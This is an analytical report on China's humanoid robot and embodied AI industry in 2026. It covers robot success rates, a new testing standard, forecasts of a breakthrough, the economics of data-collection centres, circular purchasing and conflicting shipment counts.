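The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the robot cannot recover, so a robot like Galbot's, which can try again, will do better. Even so, it helps to explain why a company can film a robot doing a long task well before it can sell one that does it. In 2026 the start-up Genesis AI published a video of a robot cooking eggs with tomatoes. According to an HK01 column, its co-founder said that most steps worked 90 to 95% of the time, but that cracking an egg with one hand and moving the chopped tomatoes with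 a knife each worked only 50 to 60% of the time. By the same calculation, both hard steps would succeed in one attempt 25 to 36% of the time.

The best success rates come from narrow tasks. Spirit AI reports 90% for simple tasks in structured living rooms, while Gao says that unscrewing a bottle cap remains difficult. OhmyNews reports that a team from Tsinghua University and AgiBot raised the success rate for packing phones from 86.7% to 98.3% by increasing the number of robots learning together from 16 to nearly 100. This was a laboratory result, and at that rate a robot packing one phone a minute would still fail about once an hour.

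Speed varies just as much. Project managers say in Global Times' *China's embodied intelligence is moving from stage to factory floor* (2026) that eight AgiBot robots in a Nanchang factory test tablet computers at 80 to 90% of human efficiency and have worked for more than 3,000 hours. In UDN's *token燒不停 應用變現成挑戰*, Dobot's chairman, Liu Peichao, says that one action in laboratory demonstrations such as folding clothes or cooking takes more than 60 seconds, and that commercial use would require cutting that time by at least half. His figure is close to the 70 seconds that LatePost's reporters measured for moving one bearing.

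A slow robot can still be worth having if it works long hours. At 85% of human speed for 20 hours a day, it does as much as a person would in 17 hours, or about two shifts. The Nanchang robots' hours of operation are therefore more encouraging than their speed. But most of that advantage disappears if someone has to stand beside the robot and correct its mistakes, and the managers' figures don't include how often people had to step in.

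### The test standard

Companies choose their own tasks and conditions, so buyers can't easily compare their results. To address this, CAICT and more than 40 other organisations drafted China's first industry standard for embodied AI. They published it on 26 March 2026 and it took effect on 1 June, according to the Hong Kong news agency ET Net.

The standard sets out a common framework, methods and measures for testing three levels of ability: basic abilities, reasoning, and the full loop of perceiving, deciding, acting and responding to the result. Testers can use static simulation, dynamic simulation, a real environment, or a combination. The drafters also built tools that calculate the results automatically and a library of more than 10,000 test tasks, covering 300 types of work in industry, homes, shops and logistics.

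Separating the levels helps to locate a failure. A robot that identifies the right cup, plans the right steps and then drops it has a different problem from one that picks up the wrong cup. Simulation is cheap and repeatable, but it reproduces friction and soft materials poorly, and these often cause grasps to fail. A buyer should therefore give much more weight to a score from a real environment.

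The standard is voluntary, since only national standards can be compulsory under Chinese law, so companies may go on advertising whichever ranking suits them. A public task library also lets developers train for the tests, which would raise scores without making the robots any better at unfamiliar work. New tasks and independent testers would reduce that risk, and the RoboArena affair shows why independence matters.

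### The dispute over a "ChatGPT moment"

In *Is China's humanoid robot industry a bubble?*, an article for the London think tank Chatham House, Kynge (2026) argues that worries about a bubble will last until humanoids have their ChatGPT moment. Much of the disagreement over valuations is therefore about when that moment will come.

By Wang Xingxing's definition, the best known, robotics will reach its "ChatGPT moment" when a robot can complete about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places from spoken or written instructions alone. If the robot failed at every task in the other places, its overall success rate would be about 64%. That would be a huge scientific advance, but few factories would accept such a rate.

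The forecasts of Unitree's CEO, Wang Xingxing, have changed repeatedly. In an April 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Unitree CEO on China's Robot Revolution* (2025), he expected a general AI model for robots by the end of 2025. In December 2025 he expected the breakthrough in one or two years, according to ET Net's *王興興：具身智能或在未來一兩年內迎來「ChatGPT時刻」* (2025). By March 2026 his estimate was two to three years, according to UDN's *宇樹科技王興興：具身智能「GPT時刻」 大概還要2到3年* (2026). In August he said two to three years at best and five to ten at worst. On 12 October he was back to one or two years and expected OpenAI's next model, GPT-7, to overcome the technical obstacles, according to Feng in *Unitree's Wang Xingxing sees tipping point for embodied robots' mass commercial adoption*.

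Between August and October, OpenAI released GPT-6. Unitree's team connected it to a G1 humanoid and gave it instructions in plain language, without any training or programming. The World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, reports that the robot washed paintbrushes while painting, played board games and found its way through unfamiliar rooms. TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027* (2026) reports that Stanford University's Movement Lab had a Unitree robot with GPT-6 Astra clean up a kitchen it had never seen, without training data from that kitchen.

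These tests are good evidence that a general model can now do much of a robot's planning, but weaker evidence that it can control the robot's hands. Wang said that the robot can easily pick up something the size of a chess piece but has trouble assembling finer parts, and that general models are poor at correcting errors once the robot touches an object. He hopes Unitree's robots will tidy a room on command by the end of 2026 or in 2027, which would be a much better test than painting.

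Other founders forecast similar dates, according to HK01, UDN, the Reuters interviews with Spirit AI and ACE Robotics, and Reuters' *Humanoid robots nearing ChatGPT moment as physical AI advances*.

| Speaker | Breakthrough | Wider use |
|---|---|---|
| Gao Jiyang, Galaxea AI | 2027 | No date given |
| Gao Yang, Spirit AI | Mid-2027 | At least eight years for homes |
| Wang Xiaogang, ACE Robotics | End of 2027 | Four to five years after the breakthrough |
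| Wang Xingxing, Unitree | Late 2027 to late 2028 | Five to ten years after the breakthrough |
| Wang He, Galbot | By 2028 | Much faster growth by 2028 |

All five run companies that benefit when investors believe a breakthrough is near. Their statements in the last column are less optimistic, and more believable because they don't help the companies raise money. If ACE's chairman is right about both, broad use will come in late 2031 or 2032, two years or more after CAICT expects the first shake-out to end. Companies could run out of money before customers arrive, even if they are right about the technology.

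Zhang Jianzhong, head of the Chinese chip designer Moore Threads, takes the sceptical view. In Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026), he points out that most vision-language-action models have around 7 billion parameters, while language models passed 100 billion parameters years ago. Many teams train theirs on a few dozen graphics processors. Zhang expects the next big advances to need thousands or tens of thousands, though his company sells these processors and would benefit from the demand.

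The two sides are closer than they sound. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a field exactly five years behind would have its equivalent in November 2027, within the range of Wang's latest forecast. But Zhang said "at least" five years, and robots may not progress as quickly as language models did. Language models could learn from the internet, whereas CAICT calls the shortage of good real-world data the main constraint on embodied AI.

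A stronger objection, from Huxiu's article, is that there may be no single moment. Millions of people could try ChatGPT free within weeks because another copy of a program costs almost nothing. But somebody has to build, deliver and maintain each robot, and its mistakes can break things or hurt people. On this view, developers will notice the breakthrough first, industrial customers later, and the public last. This is the most plausible of the forecasts, and it fits the long gaps the founders predict between breakthrough and use.

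### How better general models could hurt "brain" companies

A model like GPT-7 would most affect the developers of robot "brains", which by some counts received more than half of the sector's funding in the first half of 2026. These companies are young, and of the 35 that the technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) tracked up to mid-June, 20 were still at an early funding stage and none had reached a late one.

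The reasoning behind these investments is that hardware will become cheap and customers will pay for the AI. Gao Jiyang of Galaxea told the August conference that robot makers now earn gross margins of roughly 40 to 60%, but may eventually sell the machines at a loss and make their money from the AI. He may be right, but the AI may belong to OpenAI, Google or Alibaba, which can spread the cost of a model over hundreds of millions of users outside robotics.

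Better general models would help the whole sector. Robots could understand vague requests and plan long jobs without thousands of demonstrations, which would give more customers a reason to buy them. Vision-language-action models would also improve, since many are built on a general model. ZR-0, for example, uses one of Alibaba's Qwen models to interpret scenes. But every competitor would get the same improvement, so a start-up that had spent billions of yuan on better planning would lose much of its lead. Robot makers such as Unitree could benefit by renting a model from another company, so Wang has less to fear from GPT-7 than a company that only develops models. Unitree still plans to spend nearly half of the money from its share sale on developing its own models.

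Specialised companies still have some defences. According to the technology site ITHome (IT之家), Zhang Wei, the founder of the robot maker LimX Dynamics, argued at an event on 30 November that the industry now lacks skills more than intelligence, because large models already let robots understand instructions and think, but robots can still do few things. He does not expect a handful of companies to win the whole market, because the jobs robots do differ too much. His argument suits LimX's business, since the company opened a store for robot skills at the event, but it also matches the weakness that Unitree found in GPT-6.

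Small models can also compete on narrow abilities. The carmaker XPeng and several universities built GroundingPI, a model of about 4 billion parameters that locates objects in images. It scored 73.68 across 34 perception tests, against 71.54 for GPT-6 Astra, according to ITHome's *小鹏联合北大、港大等发布 GroundingPI 预训练模型*. In simulation, a robot system built on it did better with 50% of the demonstrations than a rival did with 75%. A small model is also easier to run on the robot itself, which avoids the delay of using a distant data centre. But GroundingPI leads by only about two points over a model that OpenAI did not design for robots, and the next general model could erase that lead.

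The safest brain companies are therefore likely to be those with object-handling skills that a general model cannot learn from text and video. A company whose main advantage is understanding instructions and planning steps is in a much weaker position, because its customers may soon be able to rent the same ability elsewhere.

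## The training centres built to collect robot data

Models learn handling skills from recordings of robots handling things, and until recently almost nobody had made any. Developers of language models could start from the internet, which holds about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text, according to an estimate in CAICT's August 2026 study of training centres. Online video is plentiful too, but a clip of somebody pouring coffee lacks the joint angles, forces and touch readings that a robot needs, so people have to produce that data one recording at a time.

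CAICT's researchers cite a rough calculation of the shortfall in robot training data. A robot model with 55 billion parameters would need 1.1 trillion tokens, assuming 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio borrowed from language models. A robot that records eight steps a second, at three tokens a step, for two hours a day on 300 days of the year would produce about 52 million tokens. At that rate, 21,200 robots would take a year to collect enough data, and would record nearly 13 million hours. The world has between a few hundred thousand and a million hours of good real-world data.

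Yao Maoqing, a partner at AgiBot who runs the data company Maniformer, puts the figure higher in The Business Times, at tens or even hundreds of millions of hours. Yao has a commercial interest in a high estimate because he sells data, and nobody knows whether the ratio for language models holds for robots. But more data does seem to help. Generalist trained its GEN-1 model on more than 500,000 hours of data, nearly twice as many as it used for the previous model, and CAICT reports an average success rate of 99% on jobs such as folding T-shirts and packing phones.

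### From the headset to a training example

China's largest training centre, in Beijing's Shijingshan district, has a mock-up of a logistics hub. *China's humanoid robot training centers multiply as sector gains momentum*, published by People's Daily Online, describes an exercise there in which a robot picks up a parcel, turns it until the barcode faces a scanner, smooths the surface and puts the parcel on another conveyor.

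To record that job, a planner first writes a task order that sets the scene, the objects, the type of robot and the number of repetitions. An operator then puts on a headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras, and takes a controller in each hand. Sensors track the controllers, and software converts their motion into angles for the robot's joints. As the robot copies the operator, a computer stores the images, joint positions and forces with time stamps. Engineers call this method teleoperation. *Take Ten-Thousand*, Chen's essay on China's robot data industry, reports that operators often suffered from fatigue and joint pain after hours of slow, repetitive motion.

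Next, software lines up the streams of data in time. If the images lag slightly behind the joint readings, the model will learn to connect each image with the wrong movement. According to CAICT, Alibaba's Qwen team tested RoboMIND, a well-known public data set from Beijing, and found that 81% of the recordings from one type of robot arm failed a check that the commands matched the robot's measured motion.

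Labellers then divide the recording into steps and describe each one. Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026) reports that rows of employees at a centre in Wuhan add notes such as "turn left" or "extend arm" every few seconds of footage. Other staff remove private or commercially sensitive details and decide whether the recording is good enough. Some centres discard every faulty attempt, while others keep failures so that models have examples of recovery.

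A finished training example consists of the images at one moment, the instruction, and the movement that came next. A two-minute recording of the parcel job, at eight steps a second, contains 960 examples. The last stage is to train a model on the new data, put it on a robot and see whether it sorts parcels better. CAICT's researchers found that some centres do too little of this testing and leave buyers to find out whether the data works.

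### How much usable data the centres produce

CAICT counted more than 70 centres in operation and 46 planned or under construction by the end of June 2026. Huxiu surveyed projects publicly announced up to August and found 106, of which 84 were operating. The market research firm Interact Analysis counted 64 in operation at the end of April, according to The Business Times' *From folding clothes to factory work*. The counts agree reasonably well despite their different dates and definitions. Construction peaked in the first quarter of 2026 and has slowed since.

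Huxiu estimates that the centres have more than 5,000 robots. Three of them have given figures from which it is possible to work out the output of each robot, here assuming 300 working days a year:

| Centre | Robots | Stated output | Hours per robot per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shijingshan, Beijing | 100 | 29,000 hours a year | 1.0 |
| Wuhan, Hubei | 46 | About 100 usable hours a day | 2.2 |
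| Cixi, Zhejiang | 40 | Over 30,000 hours a year | 2.5 |

The Cixi figure comes from Xinhua's photo report *In pics* (2026) and gives the centre's capacity, so its actual output may be lower. The technical director of Leju Robotics, which co-owns the Shijingshan centre, told People's Daily Online that a robot can generate about four hours of training data a day, but the centre's own annual figure works out to about one hour per robot per day.

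CAICT expects the centres already open to produce a combined total on the order of 10 million hours in 2026. At the rates in the table, 5,000 robots would record between 1.5 and 3.8 million hours. The rest would have to come from people recording without a robot, or from counting capacity as output. Its researchers also warn that a centre can collect much more data than a developer can train on, because recordings are delayed or rejected at every stage in between.

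Much of the usable data is also repetitive. More than 60% of the centres are general-purpose sites with mock-ups from at least three industries, but they tend to choose tasks that are easy to record and show to visitors. In the household mock-ups, operators repeatedly fold clothes and towels and tidy tables. CAICT's researchers would like the centres to record harder tasks, such as pulling a tangle of wet laundry out of a washing machine and hanging it up to dry. Even the popular tasks are recorded with few types of table and few arrangements of objects, so another hundred hours of table-tidying may teach a model very little.

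Sharing data would reduce the duplication, but robots differ in their joints, sensors and controls, which can make their data incompatible. Huxiu found that about two-thirds of the centres use a single brand, and a data supplier told its reporter that one company often has to record a task again after another has already done it. Technical standards could make the files compatible, but they would do less about the other obstacle CAICT describes, which is that companies regard their recording methods as trade secrets and don't want rivals to have the results.

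### What a centre costs and earns

A centre of several thousand square metres costs from tens of millions to more than 100 million yuan to build, according to CAICT. Robots are the largest expense. A hundred humanoids at several hundred thousand yuan each cost tens of millions, and mock-up kitchens and production lines can add tens of millions more. Running the centre costs up to several million yuan a year.

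The centres sell data, and some also offer model training, joint research and testing. Huxiu puts the price of robot data at 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour. IT Juzi estimates that recording costs about 275 yuan per usable hour at a large, established site. The cost can reach several thousand yuan at a small one.

CAICT's researchers calculate that a centre that cost 50 million yuan and produced 100,000 hours of data a year would take more than three years to recover the investment, even if it sold all the data. That implies a surplus of less than 170 yuan per hour of data, so they seem to have assumed lower prices or higher costs than those above. But the volume they assumed is generous, since Shijingshan produces less than a third as much with 100 robots. Its owners have invested 200 million yuan so far. If it sold all its data at 1,000 yuan an hour and had no expenses, it would still need nearly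 seven years to recover that investment.

The centres are unlikely to sell every hour of data they collect, because the leading robot makers record their own and smaller companies can't afford to buy much. One centre's manager told Huxiu that many customers buy a trial batch and see whether it improves their models before ordering more.

Teleoperation also competes with cheaper ways of collecting data that don't require a robot. A worker can wear a head-mounted camera or do the job with a handheld gripper built like a robot's. Researchers at Tsinghua University trained a model called RDT2 on more than 10,000 hours of gripper recordings from homes, and the model outperformed π0.5 at folding clothes and clearing tables, CAICT reports. A centre with 100 teleoperated humanoids can't easily switch to these methods or recover most of the money it spent on robots.

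One early centre, in Beijing's Shougang Park, stopped operating less than 18 months after it opened in March 2025, according to *当地方政府成为机器人的第一大客户* (2026), a contributor's column on the business site TMTPost. The centre opened with plans for 108 robots, and district officials had hoped for a data-services market worth 5 billion yuan within three years. The centre's lead organisation said the data was not good or precise enough, and the operator, RealMan, moved to guiding robots remotely in real workplaces.

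### The Liuzhou centre

In October 2025 UBTech won a public tender to equip a training centre in Liuzhou, an industrial city in the southern region of Guangxi. The contract was worth 126 million yuan, or about $18 million, according to TechNode's *UBTECH's Walker series humanoid robot orders exceed 630 million yuan in 2025* (2025). People's Daily Online's *Robot 'interns' hit the factory floor in S China's Guangxi* reports that the centre has 120 humanoids and full-size copies of local production lines, including one for the city's river-snail noodles.

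Reuters' *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) describes more than 100 robots standing in rows, while a dozen trainers in headsets guided some of them through sorting crates, packing noodles and making coffee. A novice might need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, and an experienced trainer might need 50.

If each attempt took 30 seconds, an illustrative assumption, a trainer could make 960 in an eight-hour shift. A novice would finish the day with about three usable movements and an experienced trainer with 19, so a dozen experienced trainers would produce about 230. People's Daily Online gives the centre's output as tens of thousands of data points a day, which may refer to individual moments within the movements. At eight steps a second, 230 movements of 30 seconds each contain about 55,000 such moments. The manager of the Shijingshan centre, by contrast,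 claims a pass rate of 99% for its recording tasks. The two centres almost certainly apply different standards, and a buyer has no simple way to tell which data is better.

Three staff members told Reuters that the centre depends on subsidies and has no clear path to profit, because its running costs are high and data prices are low. The prices that Huxiu found support their account. At those prices, the Liuzhou centre would have to sell between 126,000 and 252,000 hours of data to recover the 126 million yuan. With 120 robots working at the rates of the three centres in the table, that would take between one and a half and seven years, not counting the cost of wages. It would probably take longer, because a dozen trainers cannot keep 120 robots busy.

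### Circular purchasing

UBTech has already sold its robots for the Liuzhou centre, whether or not the centre ever makes a profit. LatePost described an arrangement in which the robot maker also owns part of the centre. According to VietTimes, Huxiu reported that local governments usually provide 80% or 90% of a centre's capital and a robot company provides the rest, and that the centre then buys equipment from the same company.

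Suppose, as an invented example, that a city and a robot maker set up a centre with 100 million yuan. The centre spends 60 million on the maker's robots, which cost 30 million to build, and the other 40 million on the site and wages. It finds no buyers for its data and closes with nothing left.

| Invented example (million yuan) | Shares of 90:10 | Shares of 80:20 |
|---|---|---|
| City invests | 90 | 80 |
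| Maker invests | 10 | 20 |
| Maker books as revenue | 60 | 60 |
| Maker's cash gain after building the robots and losing its stake | 20 | 10 |
| City's loss | 90 | 80 |

In both cases the centre has failed and the city bears nearly all the loss, but the maker still makes a net gain. In the first case, the maker also invested 10 million yuan and received 60 million in revenue, which it can show to investors in its next funding round. That revenue may be genuine, since the maker delivered real robots. But the order depended partly on the maker's own money, and the city has little reason to place another.

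Money spent on robots can return to the centre if it sells its data to the robots' maker. The Financial Times found that most of the centres' data goes to robot companies and only a little to users such as carmakers, according to a summary on UDN. Investors compared the arrangement to Nvidia's investments in AI companies that buy its chips.

It is unclear how common this is, but company documents confirm parts of it in a few cases. The Shijingshan centre is the best documented. The Business Times reports that a state-owned company holds 67% of the centre and Leju 33%, and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025) describes Leju's Kuavo humanoids training there. According to the TMTPost column, Leju's prospectus shows that data collection brought in 79.9 million yuan in 2025, or 45% of Kuavo revenue. One large customer, a Shijingshan development company, bought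 goods worth 33.4 million yuan. Trade press accounts of the prospectus add that the district's state-assets office controls both this customer and a fund that owns shares in Leju.

Shijingshan therefore fits the pattern that LatePost described. Leju disclosed these links, and it carries more risk than Huxiu's ratios suggest. In the hypothetical example, the maker would lose 3 million yuan with a 33% stake, instead of gaining 10 or 20 million.

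According to CAICT, a city investment company and UBTech jointly run a centre in Fangchenggang, another city in Guangxi. KrASIA's *UBTech lands major contract* reports that UBTech also won a 264 million yuan contract for a centre and an AI education project there. UBTech is therefore both supplier and operator, but this doesn't establish that it owns a share. Published accounts of the Liuzhou centre describe an ordinary tender, so its poor finances are not evidence of circular purchasing.

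Other claims are more serious but less well supported. In *数采商眼里的具身智能* (2026), Caijing magazine's investigation of the data trade, suppliers describe robot companies creating orders to help themselves raise money and go public. The TMTPost column recounts one of the investigation's examples, a deal worth several million yuan in which one side bought hardware and the other bought data, but neither delivered anything and they only adjusted their accounts. The supplier who described the deal used a pseudonym, and Caijing did not name the companies.

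Shao Tianlan, founder of the robotics company Mech-Mind, made a similar accusation in September, writing that some companies used data centres and related parties to create "false, unsustainable revenue". Shao named Galbot, which replied that it would not join a pointless war of words and had reported the remarks to the police. No regulator or auditor has confirmed either Caijing's account or Shao's accusation.

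Cities and robot makers can both want a data centre for reasons that have little to do with selling data. Cities offer orders to attract companies, and robot makers told Huxiu that some of them ask for such orders when they negotiate a move. A person who had worked on several such deals said that bringing in a factory for complete robots takes a long time, while a data centre needs only a site, robots and staff.

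### The case for public funding

Recording robot data is expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing. If ten companies each pay to record the same towel-folding, nine are wasting money, but none has a reason to pay for recordings that its rivals can use. Economists usually see this as a good reason for public funding. Jay Huang, an analyst at Bernstein Research, argues in Emirates247 that the government's support for shared data benefits everyone.

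A centre run by the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics comes closest to this model. It recorded more than 3 million entries in its first four months and released over 300,000 of them openly, according to FreshPlaza's *Chinese robotics data centre uses fruit washing tasks to train AI models*. A staff member said the approach could cut smaller companies' data costs by more than half. The organisation also released RoboMIND, which developers have downloaded more than 6 million times, according to Xinhua's *In pics* (2026). Downloads are a weak measure of usefulness, because much of RoboMIND's data from one type of arm failed Alibaba's check. However, Alibaba could find the fault only because the data was public.

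At a centre, engineers can also change the lighting, move an object or interrupt the robot hundreds of times without stopping a customer's production line, then record more data for whatever went wrong. CAICT's researchers see this combination of recording, training and testing as the centres' long-term purpose. AgiBot and Galbot, which contributed to the study, both run centres and so have some interest in that conclusion.

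In The Business Times, Zhu Kai, the manager of the Shijingshan centre, compares the training centres to older infrastructure, most of which was paid for with state capital. The comparison works for centres whose data any company can use, but it is much weaker for a centre that has one brand of robot and sends its recordings mainly to that robot's maker. Marco Wang of Interact Analysis says that the centres help small start-ups but that there are signs of an investment bubble, according to Kenh14's *Bên trong công xưởng 10.000 m2, hàng trăm người Trung Quốc*, which retells a report by the magazine Rest of World.

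Officials have begun to address the sharing problem. The industry ministry's standards committee has issued a data quality standard and is drafting a five-star rating for centres, according to CAICT. The National Data Administration, the agency in charge of data policy, has promised further standards and guidance for local governments, UDN reports. A city could go further and release money to a centre only after it has published data that other companies' robots can use.

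Local governments are already providing less money. The operator of a large centre in south China told Huxiu that public funding had shrunk noticeably in 2026 and that the centres would have to find a real business model. Centres that robot makers built to collect data for their own models will still have a user for that data. A centre that depended on a single construction grant may have a hundred robots but no money to pay the people who operate them with headsets.

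## Who buys the robots

A robot that a training centre buys counts as one shipment, even if the centre cannot afford to operate it. Robot makers and officials still cite shipments as their main evidence of demand, and the published totals for the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two.

### Why the shipment counts disagree

Counterpoint Research (2026) estimated that more than 22,000 humanoid robots were shipped worldwide. Smart Analytics Global, a research firm in California, counted about 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. UDN's *大陸人形機器人出貨 占全球78%* gives two higher worldwide figures from the market research firm IDC and the consultancy Frost & Sullivan.

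Two Chinese industry bodies counted only China's robots and still reported high totals. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance claims more than 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026). The China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 claims more than 40,000, or 97% of the world total (Global Times, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026).

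| Count | Humanoids, first half of 2026 | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| SAG | About 19,100 | World |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 | World |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | World |
| Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000 | Chinese makers |
| Frost & Sullivan | 36,000 | World |
| Committee of 100 | Over 40,000 | China |

In *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, Liao Yifan (廖一帆, 2026) of China Economic Net compares the committee's figure with one from a March report, which put China's full-year 2025 shipments at about 14,400. Liao warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the counting method was not disclosed for either.

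Most of the gap is in the counts for smaller companies. Counterpoint attributes about 9,700 robots to AgiBot and more than 7,000 to Unitree, which leaves roughly 5,300 for all other makers in the world. If those two figures are right, a Chinese total of 40,000 would mean that other Chinese companies accounted for more than 23,000. Galbot, third in Counterpoint's ranking, shipped about 1,100.

Small, cheap robots could make up part of the difference. Xinhua's *China's embodied AI enters critical phase for large-scale application* (2026) reports that Bumi, a 98-centimetre humanoid that chats with children and teaches them programming, has sold thousands of units on the shopping site JD.com since April. Only about 3,000 robots in Counterpoint's total came from makers outside its top five, a group that includes Bumi's maker. A count that included every two-legged educational robot would be much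 higher. The committee may also have counted orders, or robots that makers built for their own use, but nobody can check this without a published method.

Even companies that publish their definitions of a humanoid differ. SAG includes the wheeled robots in AgiBot's G series, according to Humanoid.guide's *AgiBot overtakes Unitree in humanoid shipments before IPOs*, and Counterpoint also lists that series among AgiBot's products. Xataka's *Los envíos de robots humanoides se han triplicado* reports that Unitree objects to counting wheeled robots as humanoids. In a January statement about its 2025 sales, Unitree counted only humanoids sold and delivered to end customers, excluding orders and wheeled models. UBTech's figure for full-size humanoids covers robots more than 160 centimetres tall and excludes toys and remote-controlled machines, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's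 *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026).

By that definition, UBTech sold 1,079 humanoids in 2025, about a fifth as many as Unitree. But those robots brought in 820 million yuan, or about 760,000 yuan each. Frost & Sullivan ranks UBTech first in the world by humanoid revenue for that year.

The independent research firm Omdia estimated Unitree's 2025 shipments at 4,200, and Unitree then corrected the figure to more than 5,500, as corematter recounts in *The Involuted Biped*. Counterpoint's total for 2026 is still the best one to work with, because it is broken down by maker and by use, and the estimates from SAG and IDC are within 15% of it. SAG also ranks the same five makers in the same order, as Forbes noted in a comparison that Counterpoint excerpted.

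### What the robots do

According to Xataka, Counterpoint divides the first half's shipments as follows:

| Use | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% |
| Data production and research | 27% |
| Service and guiding visitors | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% |
| Warehousing and logistics | 4.9% |

In WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), SAG's founder, Linda Sui, puts industrial and commercial applications at more than 70% of shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier. This may be consistent with Counterpoint's breakdown, where all the listed uses except data production and research add up to 70.3%. SAG would get its result if it classed robots hired out to dance as a commercial application. That label is defensible, but only about 18% of the robots in Counterpoint's breakdown went to factories and warehouses.

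The share of practical work seems to be rising. IDC (2026) wrote in April that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85% of deployments. The nearest equivalent in Counterpoint's figures for the first half is about 80%.

### Who pays

Chinese public bodies and state-owned companies publish many of their larger purchases as tenders. Private companies seldom have to, so tenders understate private demand.

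The Scene Application Alliance found more than 218 winning bids for humanoids and other embodied AI in the first half of 2026, worth over 1.723 billion yuan, according to Chaoyong AI. Education and research institutions accounted for 55.5%, industrial and technology companies for 21.1%, and government and public platforms for 20.6%. CAICT used the same percentages in its October report, according to Tong Xin.

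These are almost certainly shares of the number of tenders, because schools spend much less than half of the money. *宇树IPO背后的302份招标书* (2026), an article by Huang Yiting on the portal NetEase (网易), covers tenders from Chinese New Year 2025 to the end of June 2026. Huang went through 749 projects and kept the 302 in which the buyer acquired humanoids. These projects were worth 1.838 billion yuan in total. Schools ran 205 of them, or 68%, but state-owned companies paid 74% of the total value.

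State-owned companies typically place much larger orders than schools. They spent 1.367 billion yuan on at most 95 projects, an average of at least 14 million per project. Schools averaged no more than 1.7 million yuan per project, since two ordinary companies accounted for about 7% of the money, leaving at most 19% for schools. Schools typically buy a few robots for a laboratory, while large orders from state-owned companies are often for an industrial base or a data-collection centre. Robot makers own part of some of these centres, so those purchases are weaker evidence of demand than their size suggests.

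A few large projects can therefore change the trend. Huang counted two projects worth about 500,000 yuan in February 2025 and 72 projects worth 896 million yuan in June 2026. The June projects account for nearly half the money in the period. MIIT and the agency for state-owned companies announced their programme to train robots in real workplaces that same month. Buyers must have planned many of the June purchases before the announcement, but the timing suggests that policy and demand are hard to separate.

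VietTimes reports that state-owned companies paid 74% of the value of 30 tenders for humanoid robots, citing a review it attributes to the Chinese news site The Paper. This appears to be Huang's review with a digit missing from the number of tenders, since the percentage is identical, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

Unitree's accounts also cover sales made without a public tender. In the first three quarters of 2025, research and education accounted for 73.6% of its humanoid revenue, commercial and consumer uses for 17.39%, and industrial applications for 9.01%. Chaoyong AI, citing Unitree's listing documents, reports that a narrower category of smart manufacturing, inspection and similar work brought in 15.7 million yuan, or 2.64% of humanoid revenue.

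Unitree sells robots to universities at a profit. Universities want a machine that researchers can program and take apart, so a robot can suit them even if it can't do a job. But the number of robotics laboratories is limited, and a company valued on the assumption that robots will replace workers needs many more buyers.

According to VietTimes, JPMorgan's analysts said in September that investors should find out how much of a robot maker's revenue comes from government-linked projects, because such demand may not last. They also expect makers to cut prices to win market share.

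### Robots that stand idle

The robots that CAICT's researchers found idle between bookings work in showrooms or at events. Some are switched on for fewer than ten days a month. Entertainment is the largest use in Counterpoint's breakdown, so thousands of robots could be affected.

Idle time matters less to a university than to a rental company. A university may use a robot for two experiments a month and still consider it money well spent, as with other laboratory equipment. A rental company earns nothing on days when its robot isn't rented out. If the robot works ten days in thirty, the company can accept up to three times as many bookings before it needs another one. Today's shipments to rental companies may therefore reduce next year's orders.

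Rental prices are consistent with this. The daily rate for a humanoid fell from more than 10,000 yuan to several thousand in the second half of 2026, according to Gao Ze (高泽, 2026) in *具身智能2026下半场*, an article for the business outlet Baobian. The drop may reflect a surplus of robots competing for the same trade fairs, although cheaper robots would lower rents even in a healthy market.

Some people inside the industry share the worry. Chaoyong AI reports that Shi Xiaoxin, who led robot products at the carmaker XPeng, asked before resigning where anyone would put 10,000 robots once they were built.

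### From framework agreement to payment

Companies announce orders at different stages of a sale. The earliest is often a framework agreement, which states intended purchases but does not fix delivery or payment, so a customer can sign one for a billion yuan and never buy a robot. A purchase contract is firmer because it sets the number of robots, the price, the delivery date and the standard the robots must meet.

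The maker then builds and ships the robots, and the customer tests them against the contract, a step called acceptance. Until the robots pass, the maker usually cannot book the sale as revenue, and the customer may hold back much of the payment.

In 2021 Yinghe Robotics took on a project for an automated light bulb workshop at Foshan Lighting. Two years after the deadline, the project had still not passed final acceptance. A court ordered Yinghe to return 26.9 million yuan and remove the equipment at its own expense, Chaoyong AI reports.

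Robots can also move fairly smoothly from production to sale. Liao cites Unitree's prospectus, which reports that the company built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked 5,215 as sales. Some of the shipped robots were still awaiting acceptance at the end of the year. About 5% of shipments had not yet become sales, a small gap for a company growing so fast.

An investor interviewed by Gao found a much larger gap at one start-up, whose pitch listed orders worth several hundred million yuan. After the investor removed framework agreements without delivery dates and statements of interest from local governments, the total fell by more than 80%, leaving tens of millions of yuan in contracts with delivery dates and acceptance standards. The investor now asks companies to report separate totals for framework agreements, intended orders, formal contracts, accepted deliveries and money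 received.

The same investor says that companies have since stopped announcing a billion yuan of orders and now announce a "strategic cooperation", a place on a state-owned company's supplier list, or the delivery of a "first batch". The investor asks for the contract, the purchase order number or the acceptance form, and disregards the claim if the company cannot produce one.

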